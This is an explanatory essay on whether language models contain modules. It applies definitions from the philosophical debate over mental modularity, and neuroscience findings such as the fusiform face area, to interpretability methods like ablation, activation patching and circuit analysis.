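# Finding Modules in Neural Networks: Lessons from the Debate over Mental Modules

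## The question and the background it needs

A module is a part of a system that does a particular job with some independence from the rest. Philosophers and psychologists have argued since the early 1980s about whether the mind has modules, and neuropsychologists, who study which abilities people lose after brain damage, have supplied much of the evidence. More recently, researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how artificial neural networks work internally, have made similar claims about modules in these networks. They mostly study large language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

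Researchers have claimed to find modules of different sizes in language models. In 2024 AlKhamissi and colleagues compared the activity of language models on sentences and on lists of non-words, then switched off the units whose activity differed most. Performance fell, and they concluded that these units form a "language network" like the one neuroscientists describe in the brain. Zhang and colleagues reported a "core linguistic region" among a model's parameters in the same year. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, dispute both conclusions. Other researchers work on a much smaller scale, looking for the handful of components that a model uses to choose between "is" and "are".

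The claim that a network has a language module or an arithmetic circuit could mean several things. For language, it could mean that certain units are more active on language than on other input, that the network cannot handle language without them, or that the network needs them for language and for nothing else. The last claim is much stronger, and it is the one that the word "module" suggests. An experiment that supports one of these claims may leave the others open. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, draw two related distinctions: a network can represent information without using it, and a researcher can show that a component matters to a behaviour without knowing what the component does.

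Which claim is true affects what developers can do with a model. If an ability has its own part of the network, a developer could monitor that part, explain the ability without explaining the whole model, or remove dangerous knowledge and leave the rest intact. If many abilities share the same parts, removing one will damage others. Separate parts could also help developers check that a model lacks a capability, which behavioural tests cannot verify, though they can confirm that a model has one (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). The same paper warns that finding the right part does not guarantee control over the behaviour, partly because other components may compensate if that part is removed. The useful part need not be a set of neurons. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, report networks without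 specialised neurons in which researchers can still intervene on one computation at a time.

### What a transformer is made of

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, at each position in the row, a score for every token that might come next. Researchers call these scores logits. Between input and output, each position has its own running list of numbers, the residual stream, which starts as an encoding of the token at that position. Each layer of the network then adds to the list twice:

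new stream = old stream + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP

Ignoring some rescaling steps, each layer adds to the stream rather than replacing it, so the stream at any depth equals the original encoding plus everything earlier components have added. Researchers say a component "reads from" the stream when it takes the current numbers as input and "writes to" the stream when it adds to them. In principle, any component can therefore use what any earlier one wrote. Nothing in this design separates grammar from arithmetic, so if a transformer has a grammar module, the module arose in training.

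Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a weight for that position and each earlier one, extracts some information from each, and adds the weighted sum to the stream at its own position. In "The keys to the cabinet", a head at "cabinet" can copy from "keys" the fact that the subject is plural.

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works within a single position, on whatever the heads have brought there. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), once a head has carried "Golden Gate" to the position of "Bridge", an MLP can combine the two into a representation of the landmark. An MLP consists of neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes it through a fixed nonlinear function (the original transformer used one that turns negative values into zero). The result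 is the neuron's activation. The neuron then adds a fixed pattern of numbers to the stream, scaled by that activation.

For a sense of scale, pythia-1b, a small open model that interpretability researchers often use, has 16 layers. Each layer has 8 attention heads and 8,192 MLP neurons, for a total of 128 heads and about 131,000 neurons. The stream holds 2,048 numbers at each position.

Some newer models, such as DeepSeek-V3, replace the single MLP in a layer with a mixture of experts, which consists of many smaller MLPs and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The design guarantees only that the experts have separate weights, not that each one specializes in a subject such as chemistry or French, as the name "expert" might suggest. We have to study the trained model to find out what each expert does.

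### Finding the parts that a task depends on

Researchers often study a component by recording when it is active, or by training a small classifier to read some property of the input off its activations. These methods can show that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, give the analogy of throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. With good enough equipment, someone could work out the word from the ripples, but the pond does nothing with the word. To learn what a network uses, researchers have to change something inside it and see what happens to the output.

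Subject-verb agreement is a convenient test case. "The keys to the cabinet" should continue with "are", and "The key to the cabinet" with "is". The nearest noun is "cabinet" in both, so a model that relied on it would get one of them wrong. The sentences differ in only one word, so any difference inside the network between the two runs comes from the number of the subject. The agreement gap, defined as the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is", measures performance. It should be positive for "keys" and negative for "key".

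Ablation means switching off or overwriting part of the network to see what it can no longer do. The researcher sets a component's activation to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and checks how far the gap shrinks. Zero is the cruder choice, since the rest of the network may rarely have received that value. Activation patching is more targeted. The researcher runs the model on the "key" sentence and stores the activations, then runs it on the "keys" sentence and replaces one head's output with the stored value. If "is" now gets the higher score, that head was carrying information about whether the subject is singular or plural. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) used this method to find such a head in Gemma 2B, a small Google model, and similar heads in two related models.

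Patching needs a separate run for every component, which is too slow when there are millions of them. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

estimated effect = (activation on the other sentence − activation on this sentence) × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the agreement gap changes as the activation changes. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2.0 on the "keys" sentence and 0.5 on the "key" sentence, with a gradient of 0.6. Then patching should change the gap by (0.5 − 2.0) × 0.6 = −0.9. We can get these numbers for every component from two ordinary runs of the model and one backward pass, which computes the gradients.

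The formula treats the gradient as constant, so its estimate is wrong when the gradient changes. If the gradient falls steadily from 0.6 to zero as the activation goes from 2.0 to 0.5, the true change is −0.45, half the estimate. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of this error to nonlinear steps further along in the network. The curvature of the neuron's own function gave almost no information about the error. Across three model families, the curvature of the whole downstream computation was 2 to 66 times larger, and the two curvatures were almost uncorrelated. Attribution patching is therefore best used to draw up a shortlist, which real interventions then have to check.

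From such a shortlist researchers build a circuit, a small subgraph of the network that is enough to reproduce its behaviour on a given task. The nodes are components such as heads and neurons, and the edges are the connections along which one feeds another. To test a circuit, they overwrite everything outside it and measure how much of the performance survives. This share is the circuit's faithfulness:

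faithfulness = (m_C − m_0) / (m − m_0)

Here m is the score of the full network, m_C is the score with everything outside the circuit overwritten, and m_0 is the score with everything overwritten. Suppose the agreement gap on the "keys" sentence is 3.5 in the full network and −3.5 when every activation comes from the "key" sentence. If the circuit alone gives a gap of 2.6, its faithfulness is (2.6 + 3.5) / (3.5 + 3.5), or about 0.87.

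The choice of baseline can change the score considerably. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, overwrite with average activations, which would put m_0 nearer to zero. With a baseline of zero, the same 2.6 would give a score of 0.74. The score can also exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that work against the task. Since the whole network trivially scores 1, a faithfulness score means little without the size of the circuit. Hanna and colleagues added connections in order of estimated importance until each circuit scored at least 0.85. Agreement circuits needed 0.71% of the connections on average across five models. Arora and colleagues counted neurons rather than connections, and found that about a hundred were enough to control agreement in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

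Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, found a much smaller circuit in pythia-1b, with 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten neurons at the subject's position respond strongly to plural nouns and strengthen the signal. The attention head, in layer 13, carries it to the position just before the verb, where the other eight neurons adjust the scores of the verb forms. Some of those eight push towards the wrong verb, for reasons that remain unclear.

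The evidence for this circuit comes from both kinds of intervention. On 192 pairs of sentences, the intact model had an average gap of 3.48 in favour of the correct verb, which makes that verb roughly 30 times as probable as the wrong one. Overwriting the circuit with average activations cut the gap to 0.76, a loss of 78%, which Yao and colleagues call the circuit's necessity. When they instead patched in the circuit's activations from the other sentence of each pair, the gap went to −2.29, so the model favoured the wrong verb by about ten to one. A complete reversal would have been −3.48, so the patch moved the gap by 5.77 of a possible 6.96, or 83%, which they call sufficiency. Unlike a test of faithfulness, this test leaves the rest of the network running normally. They built the circuit partly by hand and do not present it as the complete mechanism, and at least one other head carries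 some of the signal. Even so, the results are strong evidence that the circuit helps the model choose the verb.

These results don't show whether the 18 neurons form a module, because all the scores measure agreement. The same neurons might also help with pronouns or counting, and the scores would be the same. Barez and colleagues propose a separate measure, specificity, which divides the effect of an intervention on the target task by the sum of its effects on the target and a set of control tasks. If ablating a part lowers the agreement score by 2.7 points and the scores on three other tasks, measured on the same scale, by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, its specificity is 2.7 / 3.6 = 0.75. If ablation lowered all four scores equally, specificity would be 0.25. The measure's weakness is that it depends on the choice of controls. If they omit a task that also uses the part, the part will seem more dedicated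 to agreement than it is.

Ablation also needs a comparison with parts chosen at random, because damage anywhere can hurt performance. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) makes this comparison on BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 grammatical phenomena, only some of which involve agreement, and searches for the relevant units separately for each phenomenon. Switching off the top 0.5% of units had an average effect of 5.34% on performance across the phenomena, against 0.97% for random units. With 5% of units, the figures were 15.17% and 12.72%. The larger ablation did more harm, but it is much weaker evidence that the selected units in particular matter, because switching off random units did nearly as much.

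### The debate about mental modules

The philosopher Jerry Fodor set the terms of the older debate with *The Modularity of Mind* in 1983. He listed nine features that modules tend to have and argued that the systems behind perception and language have most of them. He held that central systems, which determine what a person believes and plans to do, are not modular, and he was therefore pessimistic about the scientific study of thought. He argued that a successful science requires that "nature should have joints to carve it at" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind*, 2009), meaning subsystems that behave in isolation much as they do in place. Researchers who study a circuit by overwriting the rest of the network rely on a similar assumption.

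From the early 1990s the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, and later Steven Pinker, argued that natural selection had filled the whole mind with modules, including for reasoning and planning. The philosopher Peter Carruthers gave this view its fullest defence in 2006. To make it plausible, he had to define modules less strictly than Fodor did, and some writers came to count any functionally specialised mechanism as one. Connectionists posed a different challenge by modelling the mind as a network of simple units joined by weighted connections, rather than as a computer that processes symbols. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on connectionism describes how such networks learned to recognise faces, read and detect simple grammatical structure. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described how a network can spread one concept over many units. If a single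 network can learn several skills with the same units, then distinct abilities do not require distinct parts. Transformers descend from those networks, and they allow experiments that neither side could run in the 1980s. Neuropsychologists depended largely on the injuries that patients happened to have, whereas an interpretability researcher can switch off any set of units, measure the result, and switch them back on.

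## What counts as a module

Fodor (1983), in *The Modularity of Mind*, offered his nine features in place of a definition, and counted a system as modular if it has most of them "to some interesting extent":

- Domain specificity: the system deals with only one kind of subject matter, such as faces or colours.
- Mandatory operation: it runs whenever the right stimulus arrives. English speakers cannot hear spoken English as mere noise.
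- Limited central accessibility: the rest of the mind receives the result but has little access to the steps that led to it.
- Fast processing: it finishes within about half a second.
- Informational encapsulation: while it works, it cannot draw on most of what the person knows.
- Shallow outputs: it delivers everyday categories such as "dog" and leaves theoretical ones such as "proton" to later reasoning.
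- Fixed neural architecture: it has its own circuitry in the brain.
- Characteristic breakdown: damage can disable it and spare other abilities. Some patients lose the ability to recognise faces and little else.
- Characteristic development: it matures on a regular schedule, as when children produce single words at about 12 months and complex grammar at about 24. Fodor took such schedules as a sign that the system is innate.

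The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes encapsulation as more or less essential to Fodor's notion of a module, partly because it would explain several of the other features. A system that consults little information can finish quickly, and its output will take little computation and therefore be shallow. If the system has no access to the person's goals, the person cannot decide to stop it.

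In 2006 the philosopher Jesse Prinz objected that the features do not tend to occur together. He argued that even perception and language, Fodor's best examples, rarely have most of them and often lack encapsulation. Localisation is also in doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that a brain region researchers once thought served only face perception also responds to cars and birds.

The usual reply is that Fodor offered a cluster of typical features and never claimed that any one of them was necessary. This reply can handle isolated exceptions but not frequent ones, because Fodor thought that the systems behind perception and language form a natural kind, a class whose members share many interesting properties beyond those that define it. If he was right, we can find a few of the features in a system and expect the rest. That expectation is unjustified if the features occur without one another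 as often as Prinz claims. There is even less support for it in neural networks. A researcher who finds that a few neurons handle subject-verb agreement has no grounds yet for inferring that those neurons are encapsulated.

### Stricter and looser definitions

Since Fodor's features come in degrees, two people could agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it is a module. In *Modularity and cognition*, Coltheart (1999) proposed a sharper rule, that a cognitive system is modular if and only if it is domain-specific. Experiments would then determine whether a given module is also innate, fast or encapsulated. But the rule depends on how broad a domain can be, because almost any system is domain-specific if its domain is broad enough. Fodor's own examples were narrow, such as colour perception and sentence parsing, while other writers count all of vision or all of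 language as one domain.

Massive modularity, the view that the whole mind consists of modules, needed a looser definition of "module", because reasoning can draw on almost anything a person knows and so is not encapsulated in Fodor's sense. Carruthers wrote that "by 'module' we cannot mean 'Fodor-module'". He first kept at most five of the nine features, then gave up three more, including domain specificity. The remaining two were that damage can impair a module without impairing other systems, and that other systems cannot access its inner workings. He also used "encapsulation" in a much weaker sense, requiring only that a system lack access to some of the information outside it, whereas Fodor required it to lack access to all of it.

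In *Modularity in Cognition* (2006), Barrett and Kurzban went further and defined a module as any functionally specialised mechanism, meaning one that natural selection shaped for a particular job. They compare modules to organs. Skin, the liver and the eyes all have functions, but no checklist of features would identify all three. On this view, every module is also domain-specific, but in the weak sense that it accepts only inputs with the right format. For example, a mechanism for judging how many objects are present accepts anything that vision has already divided into objects.

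This definition excludes very little, as Barrett and Kurzban accept. They think that every system in the brain carries out some specific task, so they would rather ask how a system processes information than whether it is modular. To apply the definition to a trained network, we would need a replacement for natural selection. Training is the obvious candidate, since it adjusts the weights to improve the network's predictions. But then any component that improves predictions in its own way would be a module, and the claim that a network contains modules would mean little more than that its parts do not all do the same thing.

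### Definitions that apply to any system

Two other definitions arose outside the argument over Fodor's list and transfer to networks more easily. In 1962 Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, observed that many complex systems are nearly decomposable, meaning that interactions are strong within their parts and weak between them. One of his examples was heat in a building. If a temperature difference within a room halves every 21 minutes, and the walls slow the exchange of heat a hundredfold, a difference between two rooms takes 35 hours to halve. We can therefore predict what happens in one room over an hour while ignoring the other, and to predict it over a week we need to know only the other room's average temperature.

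Near-decomposability therefore makes independence a matter of degree and of time scale, and it does not specify what each part is for. A single pass through a transformer has no direct counterpart to the time scale, because information only moves forward through the layers and nothing gradually settles. But we can still test whether effects are stronger inside a part than across its boundary.

The psychologist Saul Sternberg proposed a test for modules called separate modifiability (Sternberg 1999). Two parts of a process, A and B, are modules if one factor, F, changes A but not B, and another factor, G, changes B but not A. The factors are usually things an experimenter can vary. Because A and B are parts of a process, they need not be in different places.

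The test is simple if researchers can measure each part directly. If they can measure only the final output, they also need a rule for how the parts combine. Suppose a language model has one part that decides whether a verb should be singular or plural and another that decides its tense. We measure the logit of "were" minus the logit of "is" after four openings, with made-up numbers for the first three:

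- "Today the key to the cabinet": −6
- "Today the keys to the cabinet": −1, so the plural subject adds 5
- "Yesterday the key to the cabinet": −2, so the past adds 4
- "Yesterday the keys to the cabinet": −6 + 5 + 4 = 3, if the parts are separate and their contributions add

If the last gap were 7, either the two parts would affect each other or their contributions would not simply add. Addition is a reasonable first guess for a transformer, because every component adds its output to the same stream, but later nonlinear steps can make the combined effect differ from the sum.

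### Structure and function

Simon's definition concerns how strongly parts interact, while Coltheart's and Barrett and Kurzban's concern what the parts do. Much confusion comes from treating these as the same. A network has structural modularity if its parts are densely connected inside and sparsely connected to one another. It has functional modularity if different parts do different jobs, regardless of how they are connected.

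Neither kind of modularity implies the other. If an engineer trains two separate networks on the same task and averages their answers, the combined system has two clear structural modules that do the same job. Conversely, Saha and colleagues' networks have no specialised neurons, yet researchers can intervene on their computations one at a time. Colombo (2013), in *Moving forward and beyond the modularity debate*, brings the structural notion from network science into the philosophers' debate. He considers vague terms one of the debate's problems, but gives more weight to the lack of agreement on how to discover modules.

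Interpretability researchers typically use a functional definition close to Barrett and Kurzban's, often without stating it. They choose a task, find the components whose removal hurts performance on it, and name the components after the task. AlKhamissi and colleagues identified their "language network" in roughly this way. The name suggests that the components are domain-specific in Coltheart's sense, and perhaps encapsulated, but each property needs its own test. Researchers who look for clusters in a network's weights use the structural definition instead, so the two groups could reach opposite conclusions about whether the same model has modules without contradicting each other.

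Naming a part after its task can also fail to explain how the part does it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a similar complaint against faculty psychology, the tradition that divided the mind into powers such as judgement and memory. Critics said that explaining perception by a "faculty of perception" only described the same fact again. The complaint also applies to a language network if all we know about its units is that the model needs them for language. Computational theories can answer it by stating what a part computes and how. The account of the agreement circuit in pythia-1b partly does this by tracing the plural signal from the subject to the verb.

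### Fodor's features in a trained network

Speed and innateness have no clear counterpart in a trained network. A transformer sends every token through the same sequence of layers, so an agreement circuit is no faster than a circuit for a harder task in the same layers. The closest thing to a difference in speed is that a model can answer at once or write out a chain of reasoning first, but this distinguishes whole responses rather than parts of the network.

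A network's circuits are not normally innate, since its weights start out random and the circuits arise in training. Fodor linked innateness to localisation. He thought it "would be astonishing" if learning produced specialised brain structure on a large scale, though he allowed that it was possible in principle. A large specialised region in a language model would therefore count against his expectation, but a circuit of 18 neurons and one head is too small to count.

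In an ordinary transformer, every head and every neuron runs on every token, so mandatory operation does not distinguish one component from another. A more informative test would be whether an instruction, such as one to write ungrammatical sentences, can cancel a component's effect.

Domain specificity, encapsulation, localisation and selective breakdown all have clear counterparts in neural networks, which researchers can study by recording activations, patching and ablation. Development does too, because researchers can save copies of a network during training and see when a circuit appears. The remaining two features, shallow outputs and limited central accessibility, are harder to translate. We can ask whether a component writes something simple to the residual stream, such as "plural", but there is no agreed way to measure how shallow an output is. Limited central accessibility presupposes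 a central system, and it is not obvious what would count as one in a transformer. Later layers can read whatever earlier components wrote to the stream, but the model may be unable to describe any of it in words.

### Five cases

The differences between the definitions are clearest when we apply them to particular systems. The scores in this table are rough judgements, and new evidence could change several of them.

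| System | Fodor's cluster | Domain-specific (Coltheart) | Functionally specialised (Barrett and Kurzban) | Nearly decomposable (Simon) | Separately modifiable (Sternberg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee-jerk reflex | Most features | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Early vision | Most features, perhaps not encapsulation | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Chess skill | No | Only if a system for chess exists | No | Unlikely | Knowledge only |
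| Mixture-of-experts expert | Few features for certain | Depends on training | Depends on training | Within its layer | Weights yes, function unknown |
| Agreement circuit | Some features | Not shown | Yes, if training replaces evolution | Not shown | Half shown |

The knee-jerk reflex passes every test for a module. A tap below the kneecap makes the leg kick through a short loop in the spinal cord, which is fast, innate and almost independent of what the person knows or wants. The reflex also passes Sternberg's test, because a harder tap strengthens the kick without causing a blink, and a puff of air at the eye causes a blink without strengthening the kick. This is a slight problem for Fodor and Coltheart, who wanted to describe parts of the mind. The reflex has nearly all the features they consider important, so they can exclude it only by stipulating that a module must be a cognitive system.

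Early vision, which extracts edges, colour and motion from the light that reaches the eye, is a standard example of a module. Philosophers and psychologists still argue about whether beliefs and desires can influence it. Early vision is only partly decomposable, because later visual areas send many signals back to earlier ones. But it passes Sternberg's test when we compare it with the later decision about whether to report seeing something. The brightness of a faint light affects how well people can detect it, while a reward for saying "yes" affects how readily they report it.

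The definitions give different results for chess skill. It is not a module by Fodor's definition, because people learn chess deliberately, may think about a move for an hour, and can use anything they know, including what they know about the opponent. Barrett and Kurzban's definition also excludes it, because natural selection did not shape anything for playing chess. Coltheart's rule seems to include it, because its subject matter is very narrow, but there may be no chess system for the rule to apply to. The Open Encyclopedia distinguishes capacities, the things a person can do, from the structures that those capacities depend on, and uses chess as an example of a capacity without a faculty of its own. If players rely on the same memory, vision and planning that they use elsewhere, none of those systems is specific to chess. Sternberg's test doesn't show whether there is a separate chess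 system either. Studying openings improves a person's chess and not their arithmetic, and practising multiplication does the reverse, but this shows only that the two bodies of knowledge are separate, and the same machinery could use both.

An expert in a mixture-of-experts model has clear boundaries but an uncertain function. The other experts in its layer do not feed into it, and an engineer can retrain it without changing their weights. Whether it is encapsulated depends on what we count as input. It receives only the numbers in the residual stream at one position, which suggests strict encapsulation, but earlier components may have written almost any information there. Barrett and Kurzban point out that we can distinguish a module's inputs from outside influences on its processing only if the module works like a pipe, with an entrance at one end.

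For the agreement circuit, by contrast, we have good evidence about its function but very little about its boundaries. Ablation and patching show that it helps choose the verb, which is enough for a functional definition that accepts training in place of evolution. Coltheart's rule requires tests on other tasks, and Sternberg's requires a second factor. We know that changing the subject from singular to plural changes the circuit's output, but we do not know whether another factor, such as tense, changes another part of the model without affecting this circuit.

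Some disputes about modules are only about the word. In *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005), Bullinaria discussed a small network that David Plaut and Tim Shallice had trained to read words. Damage at one location mainly impaired abstract words, and damage at another mainly impaired concrete ones. Bullinaria accepted the result and its explanation, and concluded that the only disagreement was over whether to call the two locations modules. He noted that a module in Fodor's sense is innate, hard-wired and encapsulated, whereas an early definition of Coltheart's included none of those properties. He suggested that researchers stop using the word and instead describe their models and how well those models account for the data.

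Interpretability researchers would lose little by following this advice. If a paper reports that ablating certain neurons impairs agreement but not three other tasks, readers will know exactly what the experiment found, even if the paper never calls the neurons a module. The word is still convenient for discussing the general question of how a network divides up its work, as long as researchers name the property they tested whenever they make a specific claim.

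## Domain specificity: responding to a subject and being dedicated to it

Coltheart's rule makes domain specificity the mark of a module, but people use the term both for parts that respond to a subject and for parts that are dedicated to it. With arithmetic as the domain, a researcher could make three claims about a part of a language model:

- It responds more strongly to arithmetic than to other input. This is selectivity, and we can establish it by recording activity.
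- The model needs it for arithmetic. To show this, we have to remove or alter the part and see whether arithmetic suffers.
- The model needs it for arithmetic and for nothing else. To show this, we also have to check that other abilities survive.

None of these claims implies the next. Suppose we record from four parts of a model and then ablate each one, with these made-up results:

| Part | Activity on arithmetic | Activity on other text | Arithmetic accuracy lost | Other accuracy lost |
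|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 0.5 | 0 points | 0 points |
| B | 4.0 | 0.5 | 30 points | 30 points |
| C | 4.0 | 0.5 | 30 points | 0 points |
| D | 1.0 | 1.0 | 30 points | 0 points |

Parts A, B and C look identical in recordings because all three respond most strongly to arithmetic, but only C is dedicated to it. The model might not need A, either because another part duplicates it or because its output goes unused. B might copy earlier words and digits to later positions, which the model needs for every subject, even though B is most active on arithmetic. D is also dedicated to arithmetic, but it would not stand out in recordings. It might add the same signal to the residual stream on every input, and only later arithmetic neurons might use that signal. Selectivity is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for dedication, though it is a reasonable way to choose which parts to test.

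### The fusiform face area

The best-known dispute about domain specificity concerns the fusiform face area, a region on the underside of the brain that responds strongly when people look at faces. In *Functional specificity in the human brain*, Kanwisher (2010) argues that this area is specialised for faces. Most of the evidence comes from functional MRI, which detects increased blood flow to active parts of the brain. The area responds about twice as strongly to faces as to other objects, and it responds to unfamiliar faces, cartoon faces and cat faces. People are more likely to detect and identify a face on trials when the area responds more strongly. Researchers find it in roughly the same place in nearly everyone without brain damage.

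Kanwisher distinguishes finding that faces activate one region more than others from finding that the region responds more to faces than to anything else. The two are easy to confuse, but only the second bears on whether the region is specialised, and most imaging studies support only the first.

Both comparisons measure only brain activity. The evidence that people need the area comes from lesions in about this location, which can selectively impair face perception. But a lesion rarely destroys only one region. The evidence is cleaner for a region that responds to bodies. When researchers briefly disrupt it with magnetic pulses, people have trouble perceiving the shape of bodies but not faces or objects.

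The rival view, the expertise hypothesis, is that the area handles any category whose members a person has learned to tell apart. Most people have a lifetime of practice at telling faces apart, but they rarely need to tell one chair from another. In ordinary life, being a face and being an object of expertise therefore nearly always go together. *Activation of the middle fusiform 'face area' increases with expertise* (Gauthier, 1999) reports an attempt to separate them by training people to recognise Greebles, a family of invented objects. As the trainees became experts, Greebles activated the face area in their right hemisphere more strongly. Gauthier, Gore and Anderson then scanned bird experts and car experts, and again found effects of expertise in the right face area.

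Supporters of the face account replied with experiments. Grill-Spector, Knouf and Kanwisher (2004), in *The fusiform face area subserves face perception, not generic within-category identification*, related activity in the area to people's success at detecting and identifying faces and other objects, and reached the conclusion in their title. Kanwisher also points out that low-resolution imaging makes a region look less selective than it is. At higher resolution, no other object produces more than half the response to faces. This limits the size of the expertise effect but doesn't rule it out. If training raised the response to birds from 30% to 45% of the response to faces, for example, both sides' measurements would be correct.

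Critics complained that the expertise studies had few participants, small effects and p-values just below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance. In *P-curving the fusiform face area*, Burns, Arnold and Bukach examined how those p-values were distributed. If an effect is real, many of the significant p-values should be far below 0.05, whereas chance findings would be spread evenly below the threshold. They concluded that the published evidence supports a real expertise effect in the right face area. However, *Activation of Fusiform Face Area by Greebles Is Related to Face Similarity*, an eight-person replication of the Greeble experiment, attributed the response to how much Greebles look like faces. The two results are compatible, because a p-curve can show that an effect exists without showing what causes it.

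The area's strong response to faces is well established, but how to describe its domain is still an open question. Even a large expertise effect would not show that bird experts need the area to recognise birds. That would take evidence of what happens when the area is damaged or disrupted. A region can also be domain-specific without being innate. Kanwisher's list of specialised regions includes one for written words, and reading is too recent for a region dedicated to it to have evolved.

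### From the brain to language models

The exact position of such regions varies considerably from one brain to another, as *An efficient multifunction fMRI localizer for high-level visual, auditory, and cognitive regions* explains, so researchers first have to find them in each person. They use a functional localizer, a short scan that contrasts two conditions, and then measure the same region's response in new experiments. They need new data because spots picked for responding most to faces in one scan will look selective in that scan partly by luck.

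Neuroscientists find the language network, a set of regions mostly in the left hemisphere, by comparing brain activity while people read sentences with activity while they read lists of non-words such as "LUT REE UMLY LOND". Both tasks involve reading letters, so the difference in activity should reflect the processing of words and grammar. There is evidence for all three claims about this network. It responds much more to language than to music or arithmetic, and people with damage confined to it have serious trouble with language but can often still calculate and reason.

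AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied the same contrast to language models. They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 lists of 12 non-words, and recorded every number in the residual stream after each layer. They call each of these numbers a unit, so a Llama model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in the stream has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 units. They used a statistical test to rank the units by how reliably their activations were larger on sentences than on non-words, and called the top 1% (about 1,310 units in this model) the model's "language network".

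Every model has a top 1%, even a model with no specialised units, so selecting those units does not show that a language network exists. The evidence has to come from how they respond to other inputs. AlKhamissi and colleagues found good evidence that the units are selective. The units also preferred new sentences to non-words, and preferred language to equations, computer code and random characters. Randomly chosen units had a different pattern of responses.

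They then set the units to zero in ten models. With the top 1% ablated, Mistral 7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool", but with the same number of random units ablated, it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog". Ablating just 0.125% of the units clearly lowered scores on three language benchmarks, with an average effect of 0.8 standard deviations, against 0.1 for random units. Scores fell much more for judging whether a sentence is acceptable and whether a review is positive than for some tasks that require inferences between sentences.

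These results support the claim that the models need the units for language, but don't show that they need them only for language. In an article from EPFL, AlKhamissi's university, AlKhamissi compares the ablated models to people whose strokes impair language and leave everything else intact. But the paper acknowledges that a model without its language units cannot understand its input and so fails at every task posed in words. A person who could receive arithmetic problems only through speech would also fail at them after losing the ability to understand speech. AlKhamissi suggests testing models that also accept images. If the units are dedicated to language, ablating them should impair the reading of text in a picture but not the recognition of objects.

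### Mixed results for reasoning and social tasks

AlKhamissi and colleagues also borrowed localizers for two other human brain networks. The multiple demand network is active during many kinds of difficult task, so they contrasted hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic. The theory of mind network is active when people think about what others believe. Its localizer contrasts ten stories about someone with a false belief with ten about an outdated photograph or map. Both kinds of story require the reader to track a representation that no longer matches the world, but only in the false-belief stories is that representation in someone's mind.

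If a model has a counterpart of the multiple demand network, ablating it should reduce performance most on the hardest mathematics questions. Three of the ten models clearly showed this pattern. Four models showed evidence of units specialised for theory of mind. Phi-3.5-mini showed the mathematics pattern but not the theory of mind specialisation, so the results do not simply divide models into modular and non-modular ones.

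In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) repeated these experiments on a larger scale, with 11 language models and 5 models that also accept images. As a control, they also ablated the units that were least active during each localizer task. Ablating the most active 1% did not impair performance significantly more than ablating either the least active 1% or a random 1%. On one mathematics benchmark, ablating the least active units did the most harm. Ablating the "mathematics" units hurt performance on all three social benchmarks more than ablating the "social" units did.

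This is strong evidence against using these two localizers to find dedicated parts, but weaker evidence that no such parts exist, because the localizers were narrow. The arithmetic one contained only addition and subtraction, and units that distinguish hard sums from easy ones may have little to do with geometry. Jamaa and colleagues also looked only at the output of each layer, so they could have missed specialised neurons or heads within a layer.

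### The outlier objection

Hanna and colleagues object that the language result may have nothing to do with language. Some units in a language model have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and they argue that a method based on differences in activation will tend to select these outliers. They also argue that models depend on these units so heavily that storing their values less precisely can ruin performance. Setting the units to zero, which is a crude form of ablation anyway, would then damage every ability, including language.

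The first step of this argument needs qualification. AlKhamissi and colleagues did not rank units by the raw difference in activation but by a t-statistic, which divides the difference by a measure of how much the activation varies:

t = (mean on sentences − mean on non-words) / √(variance on sentences / 240 + variance on non-words / 240)

Suppose a unit's activations average 1.2 on sentences and 1.0 on non-words, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on each, so that t is about 4.4. If we multiply all its activations by 20, the difference between the averages rises from 0.2 to 4, but the standard deviation also rises from 0.5 to 10, so t is still about 4.4. A unit therefore cannot be selected just because its activations are large.

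A weaker form of the objection still holds. An outlier can still reach the top 1% if it reliably distinguishes sentences from non-words, and a few such outliers could cause most of the damage. Comparing with random units does not rule this out, because a random sample will usually contain fewer outliers than a sample biased towards them. A better control would be to ablate equally large units that the localizer did not select.

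Kryvosheieva and colleagues come closest to a reply in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*. They used a similar localizer to find units that distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. As a control, they took only grammatical sentences and randomly labelled half of them "ungrammatical". The units chosen in two halves of this mislabelled data overlapped by 1.03%, close to the 1% expected by chance, whereas a method that simply picked outliers should have chosen the same units whatever the labels meant. With the correct labels, the overlap was between 63% and 95%, depending on the grammatical phenomenon. When they replaced activations with their averages instead of zeros, the selected units still mattered more than random ones.

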